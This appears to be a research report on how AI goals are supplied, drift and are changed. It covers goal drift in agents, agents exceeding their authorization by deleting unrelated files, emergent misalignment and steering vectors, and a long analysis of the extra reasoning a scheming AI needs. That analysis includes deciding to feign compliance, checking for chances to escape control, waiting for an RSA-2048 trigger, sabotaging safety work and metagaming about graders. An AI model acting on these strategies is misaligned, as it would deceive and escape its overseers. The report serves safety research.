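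Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested this more directly with a model from the company Physical Intelligence that has about 5 billion weights. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the reverse, and also asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge when its data only showed food going the other way. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models on both tasks, but for the second it needed another network to turn the instruction into pictures of what the scene should look like next.

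They also took robots into four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data and gave them 14 series of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed far more of these instructions than the earlier models did. Another test was to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. All of π0.7's training data on folding laundry came from smaller, lighter robots, and it used a different grip on the large ones. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also using these arms for this task for the first time.

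π0.7 could do some short new tasks straight away, such as scooping rice into a cooker, but it couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, which takes several stages and up to five minutes. It did much better when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these coaching sessions to train a policy that chooses the next instruction. With this policy giving the instructions, the robot did about as well as it had with a human coach. The new goal required some training in how to order the steps, but no new demonstrations of the movements.

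How well the robot followed new instructions also depended on how varied its earlier training was. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied 20% of their data and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short new tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

### How firmly a goal in the prompt holds

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its prompt over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. They used the agent's *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its context, to instruct it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each stock suited only one of the two goals. Some of the news and emails the agent received each quarter favoured the other goal, but none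 contained a direct instruction to switch.

The drift score compares the agent's purchases under pressure with its purchases without it. If the agent normally spends 80% of its budget on the right stocks but spends 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, running each test 20 times. When the prompt only stated the goal, the scores after 30 quarters were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

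That wasn't enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, agents with the goal of reducing emissions first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 quarters, but in the hardest version of the test it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

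Drift mostly fell sharply when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, so context length doesn't seem to have been the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents partly imitate what they appear to have been doing, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent's history works like a second goal input that competes with the prompt.

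Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under the original pressure, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it.

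In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, leaving the rest of the conversation as it was. In a third test, they gave the agent a profit goal in the system prompt and a low-emissions goal in a user message right after it.

| Model | Recovered from another agent's drift | Switched when the system prompt changed | Followed the system prompt over the user |
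|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not fully | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | Usually |

The table shows Gemini and Claude without their extended reasoning mode. With it, Claude did switch goals when the system prompt changed.

The XLand agent coped well when its goal input changed during an episode, but two of the language models in the table kept pursuing the old goal. They may not have detected the change, or the rest of the conversation may have influenced them more. Changing a language agent's goal may therefore also require clearing the conversation history.

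Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in the right order, most models recovered fully after taking over from an agent that had drifted. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task was easier because it had fewer possible actions.

An agent's training also affects which instructions it keeps following. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when a message appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models that write software. They readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. Violations tended to increase as the context grew. The experiments covered only three pairs of values, so the results may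 differ for other instructions.

All these studies concern goals supplied in a prompt. Arike and colleagues point out that a model might hold goals it acquired in training more or less firmly than prompted ones, but they didn't test any such goals.

### Exceeding the scope of an instruction

An agent can keep its goal and still do things the user never authorized. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overeager Coding Agents* by giving agents harmless programming requests. Some agents deleted unrelated files or changed settings the user hadn't mentioned. No one had tricked them into it, and the actions weren't failures of skill.

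This behaviour is hard to measure because the wording of the test affects the result. If the prompt lists what the agent may do, the agent can follow the list without inferring any limits. When Qu and colleagues removed this information, the rate of unauthorized actions rose for every model in the comparison, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. Real users rarely write such lists, so tests that include them probably make agents look more careful than they are.

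*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) covers a broader set of 286 tasks, each run with eight model settings and three programs for operating the agent, for a total of 6,864 attempts. On a subset repeated to check the results, agents completed the task within their authorization about 75% of the time. The other 25% includes attempts that failed without exceeding their authorization, so the rate of unauthorized behaviour was lower.

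An agent's competence at a task is a poor guide to whether it will respect the task's restrictions. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents on authorized security checks, in which a client hires someone to look for weaknesses in some of its systems and declares others off limits. Each agent works first without limits, to measure its ability, and then separately with them. Success rates without limits ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%. Models with almost the same ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the limits.

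## Changing a goal that is stored in the weights

Unlike a language agent, which can be given a goal in its prompt, a network trained on one fixed objective has no goal input. Redirecting it requires retraining it, editing its weights, or altering its *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs.

### Keeping the skill and missing the target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong target.

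Other agents failed in similar ways. One was trained to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

Langosco and colleagues compare capability to understanding the dynamics of the environment, and the goal to the reward function. In CoinRun, the agent kept its capability after the change but did not pursue the intended goal, so an agent can be skilled without having the goal its designer intended. It is less clear whether the agent could have used the same skill for the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues'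 definition has no such condition, so it also covers an agent that would need new skills to achieve the intended goal.

A small share of the training data can determine which goal an agent learns. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often. But these agents trained on the mixture from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure what it would take to correct an agent that has already been trained.

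Redirecting an agent would be simple if its goal were stored in its own part of the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with separate models of how the world works and what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model only makes the planner better at pursuing the wrong goal. A programmer could redirect this planner by replacing the reward model.

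The CoinRun agent had no such part. It consisted of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values used to train the actor. The two had learned different targets. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made this wall passable, the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Correcting the critic would not redirect the finished agent, because only the actor chooses its moves.

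### Redirecting a maze solver from inside

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. The network has 3.5 million weights and had learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close by.

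About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To check that these 11 channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

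They then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. This required no change to the weights.

To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability that the network would take each step of the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, not rates of reaching the target. At a constant 0.647 per step, the network has about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step route without deviating, although it can still reach the target later if it strays.

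The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square got the network to go there more reliably than any edit, so the 11 channels are probably only part of what makes it seek cheese.

The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

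Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This suggests that the edits changed where the network registered cheese, while its tendency to go to cheese stayed the same. If so, the single-activation edit resembles giving a goal-conditioned policy new coordinates. It shows that a network can develop something like a goal input without a designer adding one. But the new target was still a place in a maze, the kind of goal the network had trained on, so making the network avoid or guard cheese could be much harder.

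### The size of a low-rank adapter

Language models have billions of weights, and developers often retrain them by adding a *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γ · B · A

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. In a *rank-1* adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2, 0) and A is (0.5, 0, 1), their product is a 3 by 3 matrix with the rows (0.5, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Every row is a multiple of A.

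A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has 4,096 numbers in B and 4,096 in A, or 8,192 in total, which is 2,048 times fewer. Each additional rank adds 8,192 numbers.

The adapter can still change all 16.8 million entries, but only in one pattern. It computes how strongly the layer's input matches A, then adds B to the output in proportion to that match. A small adapter can therefore have a large effect if the rest of the network already responds strongly to B.

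### How few numbers reinforcement learning has to change

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared training adapters with retraining all the weights. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full retraining. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 adapters on every matrix have about 3 million weights, 0.04% as many as the model's 8 billion.

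Their explanation is that this kind of training provides little information. If each attempt is only marked right or wrong, it gives the model at most about one bit. At that rate, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide at most about 320,000 bits, which fit easily into a small adapter's 3 million weights. Supervised training on written examples provides information with every token, and small adapters fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. So a small adapter can adjust how a model uses what it knows but has little room for a large body of new knowledge.

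In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further by training only a short list of numbers. Each number controls a fixed, random mixture of a matrix's strongest directions, and many matrices can share the same numbers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K, school word problems (%) | Average of six mathematics tests (%) |
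|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

With 13 numbers (26 bytes), the model's average improvement was about two thirds of what it was with full retraining. The gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the first and last rows come from earlier work, and elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues report a score of 76% for the untrained model on this test, not 88.2%.

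Thirteen numbers are too few to contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They also cite research in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified abilities the model already had. Small updates worked best in large models, and Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen may have seen similar problems before this training, which would make its abilities easier to bring out.

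Training can take many attempts even when it changes few numbers. One run on GSM8K went through about 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of about 90,000 attempts. The model also has to earn a reward sometimes, as Thinking Machines point out. If a new goal required a skill the model lacked, it would fail to learn the goal, like the Fetch arm without relabeling.

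These experiments also left the goal much the same, since the model's task was to solve mathematics problems before and after training. So they are only indirect evidence that a small change can replace a goal, though they are good evidence that it can bring out an ability.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent misalignment* is a change that looks more like a new goal. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They trained a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The affected model gave such answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

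To study this fault, other researchers built models that have it, called *model organisms*. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), earlier work produced the fault in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough. The version that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses multiplies the adapter's effect by a scaling factor of 256, compared with 64 for a rank-32 adapter. A count of trained numbers doesn't include this factor, so it understates how strongly the adapter affects the network.

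Nadaf asked whether the training creates the new behaviour or selects something the model already had. Before any harmful training, he had a 14-billion-weight Qwen model process the same answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described them as careful. The difference between the activations gave him a small set of directions, which largely agreed across four unrelated subjects.

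Training on harmful data normally led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and nearly all of those were coherent.

This is fairly direct evidence of selection, because the model could already represent a reckless speaker and the training made it answer like one. But the evidence comes from one model and one independent researcher, and some of the results are less clear. In Nadaf's experiments, misaligned answers were no more common after training on insecure code than after training on the security-course version, whereas in the original discovery they were more common after insecure code.

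The change was also much easier to make than to reverse by editing. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the trained weights, and none removed the misaligned tendency. One subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along his directions, which was only 0.3% of the total. All three edits used the same method to translate directions in the activations into changes to the weights, so another method might work. A developer can easily retrain this model into a different disposition but can't yet find that disposition in its weights.

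### Persona vectors and their side effects

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which are closely related to Nadaf's directions. A program takes a description of a trait and collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the average activations for the first group minus the average activations for the second. If the averages at three positions were (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6), the vector would be (0.8, 0, −0.2). Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. This is called *steering*, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

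Several studies used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to measure how steering affects a model's other abilities. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along vectors for moral concerns, and none lost more than 2.25 percentage points at the strengths used in the main experiments. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar loss of a couple of points at moderate strength, and worse writing at high strength.

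*PERSONA* (2026) reports no loss, and even slight gains, in three families of models. But its method adjusts the strength of steering for each question, and on MMLU it applied almost none. The result shows that the method can turn steering off when appropriate, but it provides little information about the abilities of a model with an altered personality.

Steering can severely reduce a model's accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered models by changing internal features linked to a style of answering. Steering an 8-billion-weight Llama model toward an "educational" style cut its accuracy on MMLU questions from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing among four answers would give. A 70-billion-weight model still scored 62.0% with the same style but dropped to 36.3% with a "motivational" one. Results with ordinary prompts suggested that the steering method caused most of the loss, rather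 than the styles.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering a few selected components generally did less damage than steering whole layers. The advantage was less consistent for harmful personas, and the researchers conclude that the circuits behind harmful responses partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. If so, a developer cannot replace a persona without affecting other behavior.

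Steering is also unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which the same vector had a strong effect on some prompts, none on others, and the reverse of the intended effect on a few. Vectors often failed when the prompts were reworded slightly, whereas a goal should keep influencing a system however a question is phrased.

### New behaviour or a new goal

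Langosco and colleagues proposed testing whether an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal by comparing how well two explanations predict its path. One is that the agent is pursuing one of many possible rewards, and the other is that it is following a rule without pursuing any reward. On a small grid, one agent reliably went to the wrong square, and the test gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for another agent, which had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical in large environments, but the same idea applies to a language model. If an edit has given the model a new goal, the model should keep working towards the same outcome when its starting point or the obstacles change.

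The main experiments on emergent misalignment don't test this. A judge, usually another language model, rates answers to separate questions, and a model can give reckless advice in a quarter of its answers without working towards a goal. The directions researchers measure may not even be specific to misalignment, since *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that its own direction may partly reflect the content or style of the responses. Nadaf found that most of what he had extracted was distinct from style, but that doesn't show that the persona has a goal.

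MMLU is also a narrow test of what a model has lost. Each question requires one choice, whereas pursuing a goal can take hundreds of steps, and a small rise in the error rate per step compounds. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts, but if its accuracy drops to 97%, that share falls to 5%.

Some losses are in abilities that a knowledge test probably wouldn't measure. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing the weights along directions that several misaligned models had in common. This slightly reduced the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, but its ability to portray a capable wrongdoer on request, as a novelist might ask it to, fell from 9.31 to 3.50 on his scale. The same restriction on random directions left that score at 9.56.

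## Supplied goals, internal goals and the extra work of scheming

When researchers retrain or edit a network, they choose its new goal and do the work of installing it. A schemer would have to do this work itself while behaving as if it had a different goal.

### What a goal input provides for free

A Fetch arm that pushes boxes to targets gets four things for free:

- The goal arrives as an input at every step, so the arm doesn't have to remember it.
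- Someone else decides when the goal changes.
- The arm has nothing to hide, because its designers chose the goal and want the arm to reach it.
- Training rewards the arm for reaching whichever goal it receives.

A system with a hidden internal goal has to do more for itself:

- It has to keep the goal, even though training goes on changing the weights that may store it.
- It has to work out what training rewards.
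- It has to choose to comply, although it doesn't want the rewarded outcome for its own sake.
- It has to notice when circumstances change, for instance when nobody could stop it from pursuing its own goal.

A system can also drift from a supplied goal, as language agents sometimes do. The user can then repeat the instruction, but nobody can remind the system of an internal goal they don't know about.

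### Two robots told to tidy a room

Suppose two robots have the same body and the same planner, a network that takes a room and a goal and outputs the next action. Someone tells both to tidy a bedroom with 40 things on the floor.

The first robot passes the goal "tidy the room" to its planner and starts work. The second robot wants gold coins, and there are none in the bedroom. It knows its trainers will change it if it tidies badly, and it expects that if it does well, it will later work in places with coins, so it decides to tidy. It then gives its planner the same room and goal as the first robot, and picks up the same sock.

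The coin robot needs no second policy for tidying because it uses the skill that both robots have. Hubinger (2022) makes the same point in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with a simplified model made up of a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Honest and deceptive systems need the same world model and procedure, so they differ mainly in the objective. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) sketches both systems as short programs that call the same planner. Both works assume a planner that accepts any goal, but training may not produce one.

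The coin robot does use more computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deciding how to deal with one thing on the floor takes 1,000 units. Reasoning from coins to compliance takes 500, working out what the trainers count as tidy takes 100, and checking for a chance to go after coins takes 5 per thing. How much more computation the robot uses depends largely on whether it can remember its conclusions.

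| Step | First robot | Coin robot with memory | Coin robot without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that complying pays | 0 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Work out what the trainers reward | 0 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Check for a chance to get coins | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Tidy the room | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 40,800 | 64,200 |

With memory, the coin robot reaches its conclusions once and does 2% more work than the first robot. Without memory, it has to reach them again for each thing it picks up, so it does about 60% more work than the first robot.

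The two robots could also behave differently. If the trainers judge the room from a photograph of the floor, the coin robot does best by pushing everything under the bed.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that the two would tidy equally well. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves the work, while the other does it for a large payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves bricks, because that person would have many small tastes and habits that help with the work. An AI system might have a similar advantage if its goals and working habits are hard to tell apart. He considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

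### Three kinds of extra reasoning

Carlsmith bases his speed argument on the coin robot's extra steps. He argues that training may favour other systems over schemers because schemers have to do more reasoning. He distinguishes three kinds.

One part of the extra work is deciding to play along with training. The schemer has to work out that doing well during the episode will help it get something it wants afterwards. To do so, it has to predict, for example, whether its goal would survive training and whether it would gain power later. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could plausibly do this with little effort. It might have read about the strategy, since GPT-4 could already explain the idea when he asked.

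A schemer also has to check often enough for opportunities to defect, meaning to escape human control or take over, and tell real opportunities from traps that people have set to expose it. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to steal in a country where the police watch everyone, keep trying to trick people into crimes, and control much of what they hear. Checking too much makes the schemer neglect its task, which training penalizes, but waiting too long gives people time to improve their safeguards, possibly with the schemer's help. The robot example's figure of 5 units per check holds only if checking is easy. If telling a real opportunity from a trap took 200 units, the checks alone would add 20% to the units needed for tidying.

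The remaining kind, early undermining, is optional. A schemer might put hidden weaknesses into code it writes, sabotage safety research or deliberately do badly at some tasks while still under human control. It has to plan these actions and avoid getting caught. Carlsmith points out that a spy in the Manhattan Project could pretend to be loyal just by working like everyone else, whereas a saboteur had much more to conceal. Undermining also lowers the schemer's reward whenever it departs from what training rewards. A schemer can avoid the extra work and the lost reward by behaving well until it sees a chance to escape, but it is less dangerous in the meantime.

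Deception generally takes effort. A murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent, while an innocent person can just remember where they were. However, an adult can easily fool children in a deception game. Carlsmith suspects that people who expect scheming to take little extra work are imagining a similar gap in ability between the AI system and its human overseers.

### Speed costs and complexity costs

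The extra reasoning is a *speed cost*, the computation a system does while it runs. A *complexity cost* is the space needed in the weights to specify what the system does. Schemers may have a lower complexity cost. An honest robot's weights have to specify what its trainers mean by a tidy room, or at least where to find out. A schemer can have any long-term goal that makes compliance worthwhile, including one that's very simple to specify, such as coins.

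Hubinger argues that a deceptive model isn't more complex than an honest one, even though it has to track both its own goal and its trainers'. It can work out what the trainers want while it runs, so this knowledge appears in its activations and takes up no extra space in the weights.

Carlsmith expects the saving in complexity to be tiny. Any system capable of scheming already has detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human approval, because it needs them to understand the world. Using one of these concepts as a goal instead of another should take few extra parameters. He compares the two costs with a rough calculation. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the network can't start on its task until it has decided, the speed cost is

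10 / 10,000 = 0.1% of the computation.

Carlsmith assumes that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. The extra computation that scheming requires is a thousand times as large in percentage terms. For scheming to be favored, training would have to put more than a thousand times as much weight on saving 1% of the parameters as on saving 1% of the computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect this, so his best guess is that the extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

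He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and its result depends heavily on the type of network. GPT-4 reportedly has about 120 layers, so at ten steps per layer, the same reasoning would take up about 0.8% of its computation. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, might produce 10,000 tokens with up to 10,000 steps each, or 100 million steps. If it spent ten steps on the decision once and kept the result in its written reasoning, this would slow the model by 0.00001%, less than the assumed saving in parameters. If it had to write the decision out in 20 tokens, that would take up 0.2% of its tokens.

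The extra computation and extra complexity of scheming are also hard to separate. Carlsmith notes that extra reasoning may require extra machinery in the weights, so a system that computes more may also be more complex. A system can save computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training", but the stored conclusion takes up space. Once that conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training could keep it and remove the goal that led to it, so the coin robot would go on tidying without having coins as a goal.

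### How brief or rare the reasoning could be

Memory is the clearest way to keep the extra work of scheming small. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues mainly that favoring speed works against deception, but concedes that this may fail for a system whose memory lasts from one episode to the next. Such a system could decide once to play along and spread the work of reaching that decision over all later episodes. A network might also reason about training in parallel with its task, without delaying it.

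A schemer might rarely have to think about defecting if it waits for an unmistakable signal. The usual example is the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is expected to factor it for a long time, so trainers couldn't fake a solution as a trap. A system could pursue the trained goal until it saw a solution, and only then pursue its own goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* finds that such a program would still be slightly slower and more complex than an honest one, because it contains everything the honest program does plus a test and a second goal. Carlsmith adds that the system may help people close off its chances to defect before any such obvious signal comes.

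Training may also be too loose for a little extra computation to matter. Carlsmith calls this looseness *slack*. He suggests that a 0.1% difference in computation could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or how early its developers stop training.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) goes further and guesses that speed costs don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned mainly by reinforcement learning. It proposes making a similar model begin its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then training it for about as long as R1-Zero with a mild penalty for length. The post gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive. This is only a forecast, but the experiment would test the speed argument quite directly.

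### When computation is scarce

The sceptic in *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* objects that a model without memory would need circuits in its weights that reliably derive the case for deception again on every run. Storing what the trainers want could then take less computation than working it out repeatedly. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues that this is true of most useful facts, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before it finds the right one. As evidence, it cites chess programs, where a few years of improvements to search rules save as much computation as an exponential increase in computing power would provide. The post offers this as an intuition for others to test.

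Developers could also limit computation on purpose. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) suggests that favouring programs that use less computation during training may help to select against deceptive ones. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* proposes starting training with very little computation for each action and allowing a little more only if the system can't yet do the task well. A deceptive program performs the task in the same way as an honest one but also uses computation to scheme, so the honest program fits within any limit that the deceptive one does. If the two robots had a limit of 40,000 units, only the first would finish the room.

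Carlsmith lists other measures, including putting models under time pressure, setting traps that take more thought to recognize, and making models plan in writing that people can read. All of them could make a system less useful, and some come close to using a less capable model.

Hubinger doubts that developers would accept this loss, because they build larger models to get better performance from extra computation. He also cites *double descent*, in which a network's errors on new data fall as the network grows, rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit its training data, then fall again. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would therefore give the worst results. Double descent is weaker evidence against mild pressure, since a developer can limit computation without reaching that peak. Carlsmith also reports the researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current models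 don't fit their training data.

A penalty on the average length of reasoning might hurt performance less than a fixed limit. Hubinger expects it would discourage deception on easy inputs, where the extra reasoning would stand out. On hard inputs, which need long reasoning anyway, the model might still deceive.

Pressure to answer quickly might work against scheming even in models that have plenty of computation. *Thinking about reasoning models* points out that the same weights often produce a model's quick replies and its long reasoning. Quick replies leave little room for scheming, and a model that behaves well in them will probably have a similar character when it has more time, unless training makes the two differ.

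### How much reasoning models think about their situation

No one has measured how much scheming slows a model down, but recent work shows how often models reason about how people grade or monitor them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this *metagaming*. For example, a model fixing a program might reason about whether hidden tests will check its work.

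They studied an OpenAI reasoning model during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In tests of whether it would behave well, the share of attempts in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training hadn't included such tests. In tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense also increased. In one setting, metagaming became much more common while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't just a result of longer reasoning.

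These percentages count attempts that contain any such thought, so they are a poor measure of how much computation metagaming used. If every attempt were 10,000 tokens long and a fifth of them included 20 tokens of metagaming, it would make up 0.04% of all the tokens. The tests also gave models a reason to think about oversight. In ordinary use, metagaming was rare, appearing in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

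A model's written reasoning may not show all of its metagaming. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of attempts at the end of this training but in 2.7% with the released version. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* raises the opposite doubt, questioning whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

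It is also unclear how these thoughts affect behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya got mixed results when they tried to steer their model towards believing it was in real use.

A model can think about its grader without wanting power later, so metagaming isn't scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models* reports that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 showed no traces of scheming in ordinary training. Its author thinks there is about a 15% chance of scheming in the first systems that could speed up safety research tenfold, and might have guessed 25% in 2022. A commenter objected that the OpenAI model guessed at its rewards constantly and at length. The author replied that the commenter's examples came from tests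 whose prompts pointed towards scheming.

Even so, metagaming matters for the speed argument, which depends on how much more a schemer has to think than other systems do. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as this kind of training went on. If such training teaches honest systems to work out how people grade them, they have to do that thinking too. The first robot would then also use 100 units to work out what its trainers count as tidy, and the coin robot's extra computation would come only from deciding to comply and watching for coins.

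## The argument that swapping a goal is cheap, premise by premise

The coin robot could tidy as well as the honest robot because both gave their goals to the same planner. Much of the worry about scheming rests on that picture, in which a system's abilities stay as they are while its goal changes. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A network trained on many goals can serve one more at small cost.
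2. So most of its competence is not specific to any goal.
3. Capable language models share their competence across goals in the same way.
4. A scheming model differs from a non-scheming one chiefly in the final goal that its competence serves.

If all four are true, scheming need cost little competence.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from separate works, none of which states all four premises. Research on goal-conditioned policies supports premise 1. This report adds the step from premise 1 to premise 2 and the comparison with language models in premise 3. Premise 3 has some support in *Scheming AIs*, where Carlsmith expects AI systems that match humans at varied work to have a reasoning ability they can apply to almost any task. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects something similar in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Premise 4 comes from Hubinger's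 simplified model of honest and deceptive systems. Carlsmith describes it as a common assumption but has doubts about it.

### What "small cost" covers

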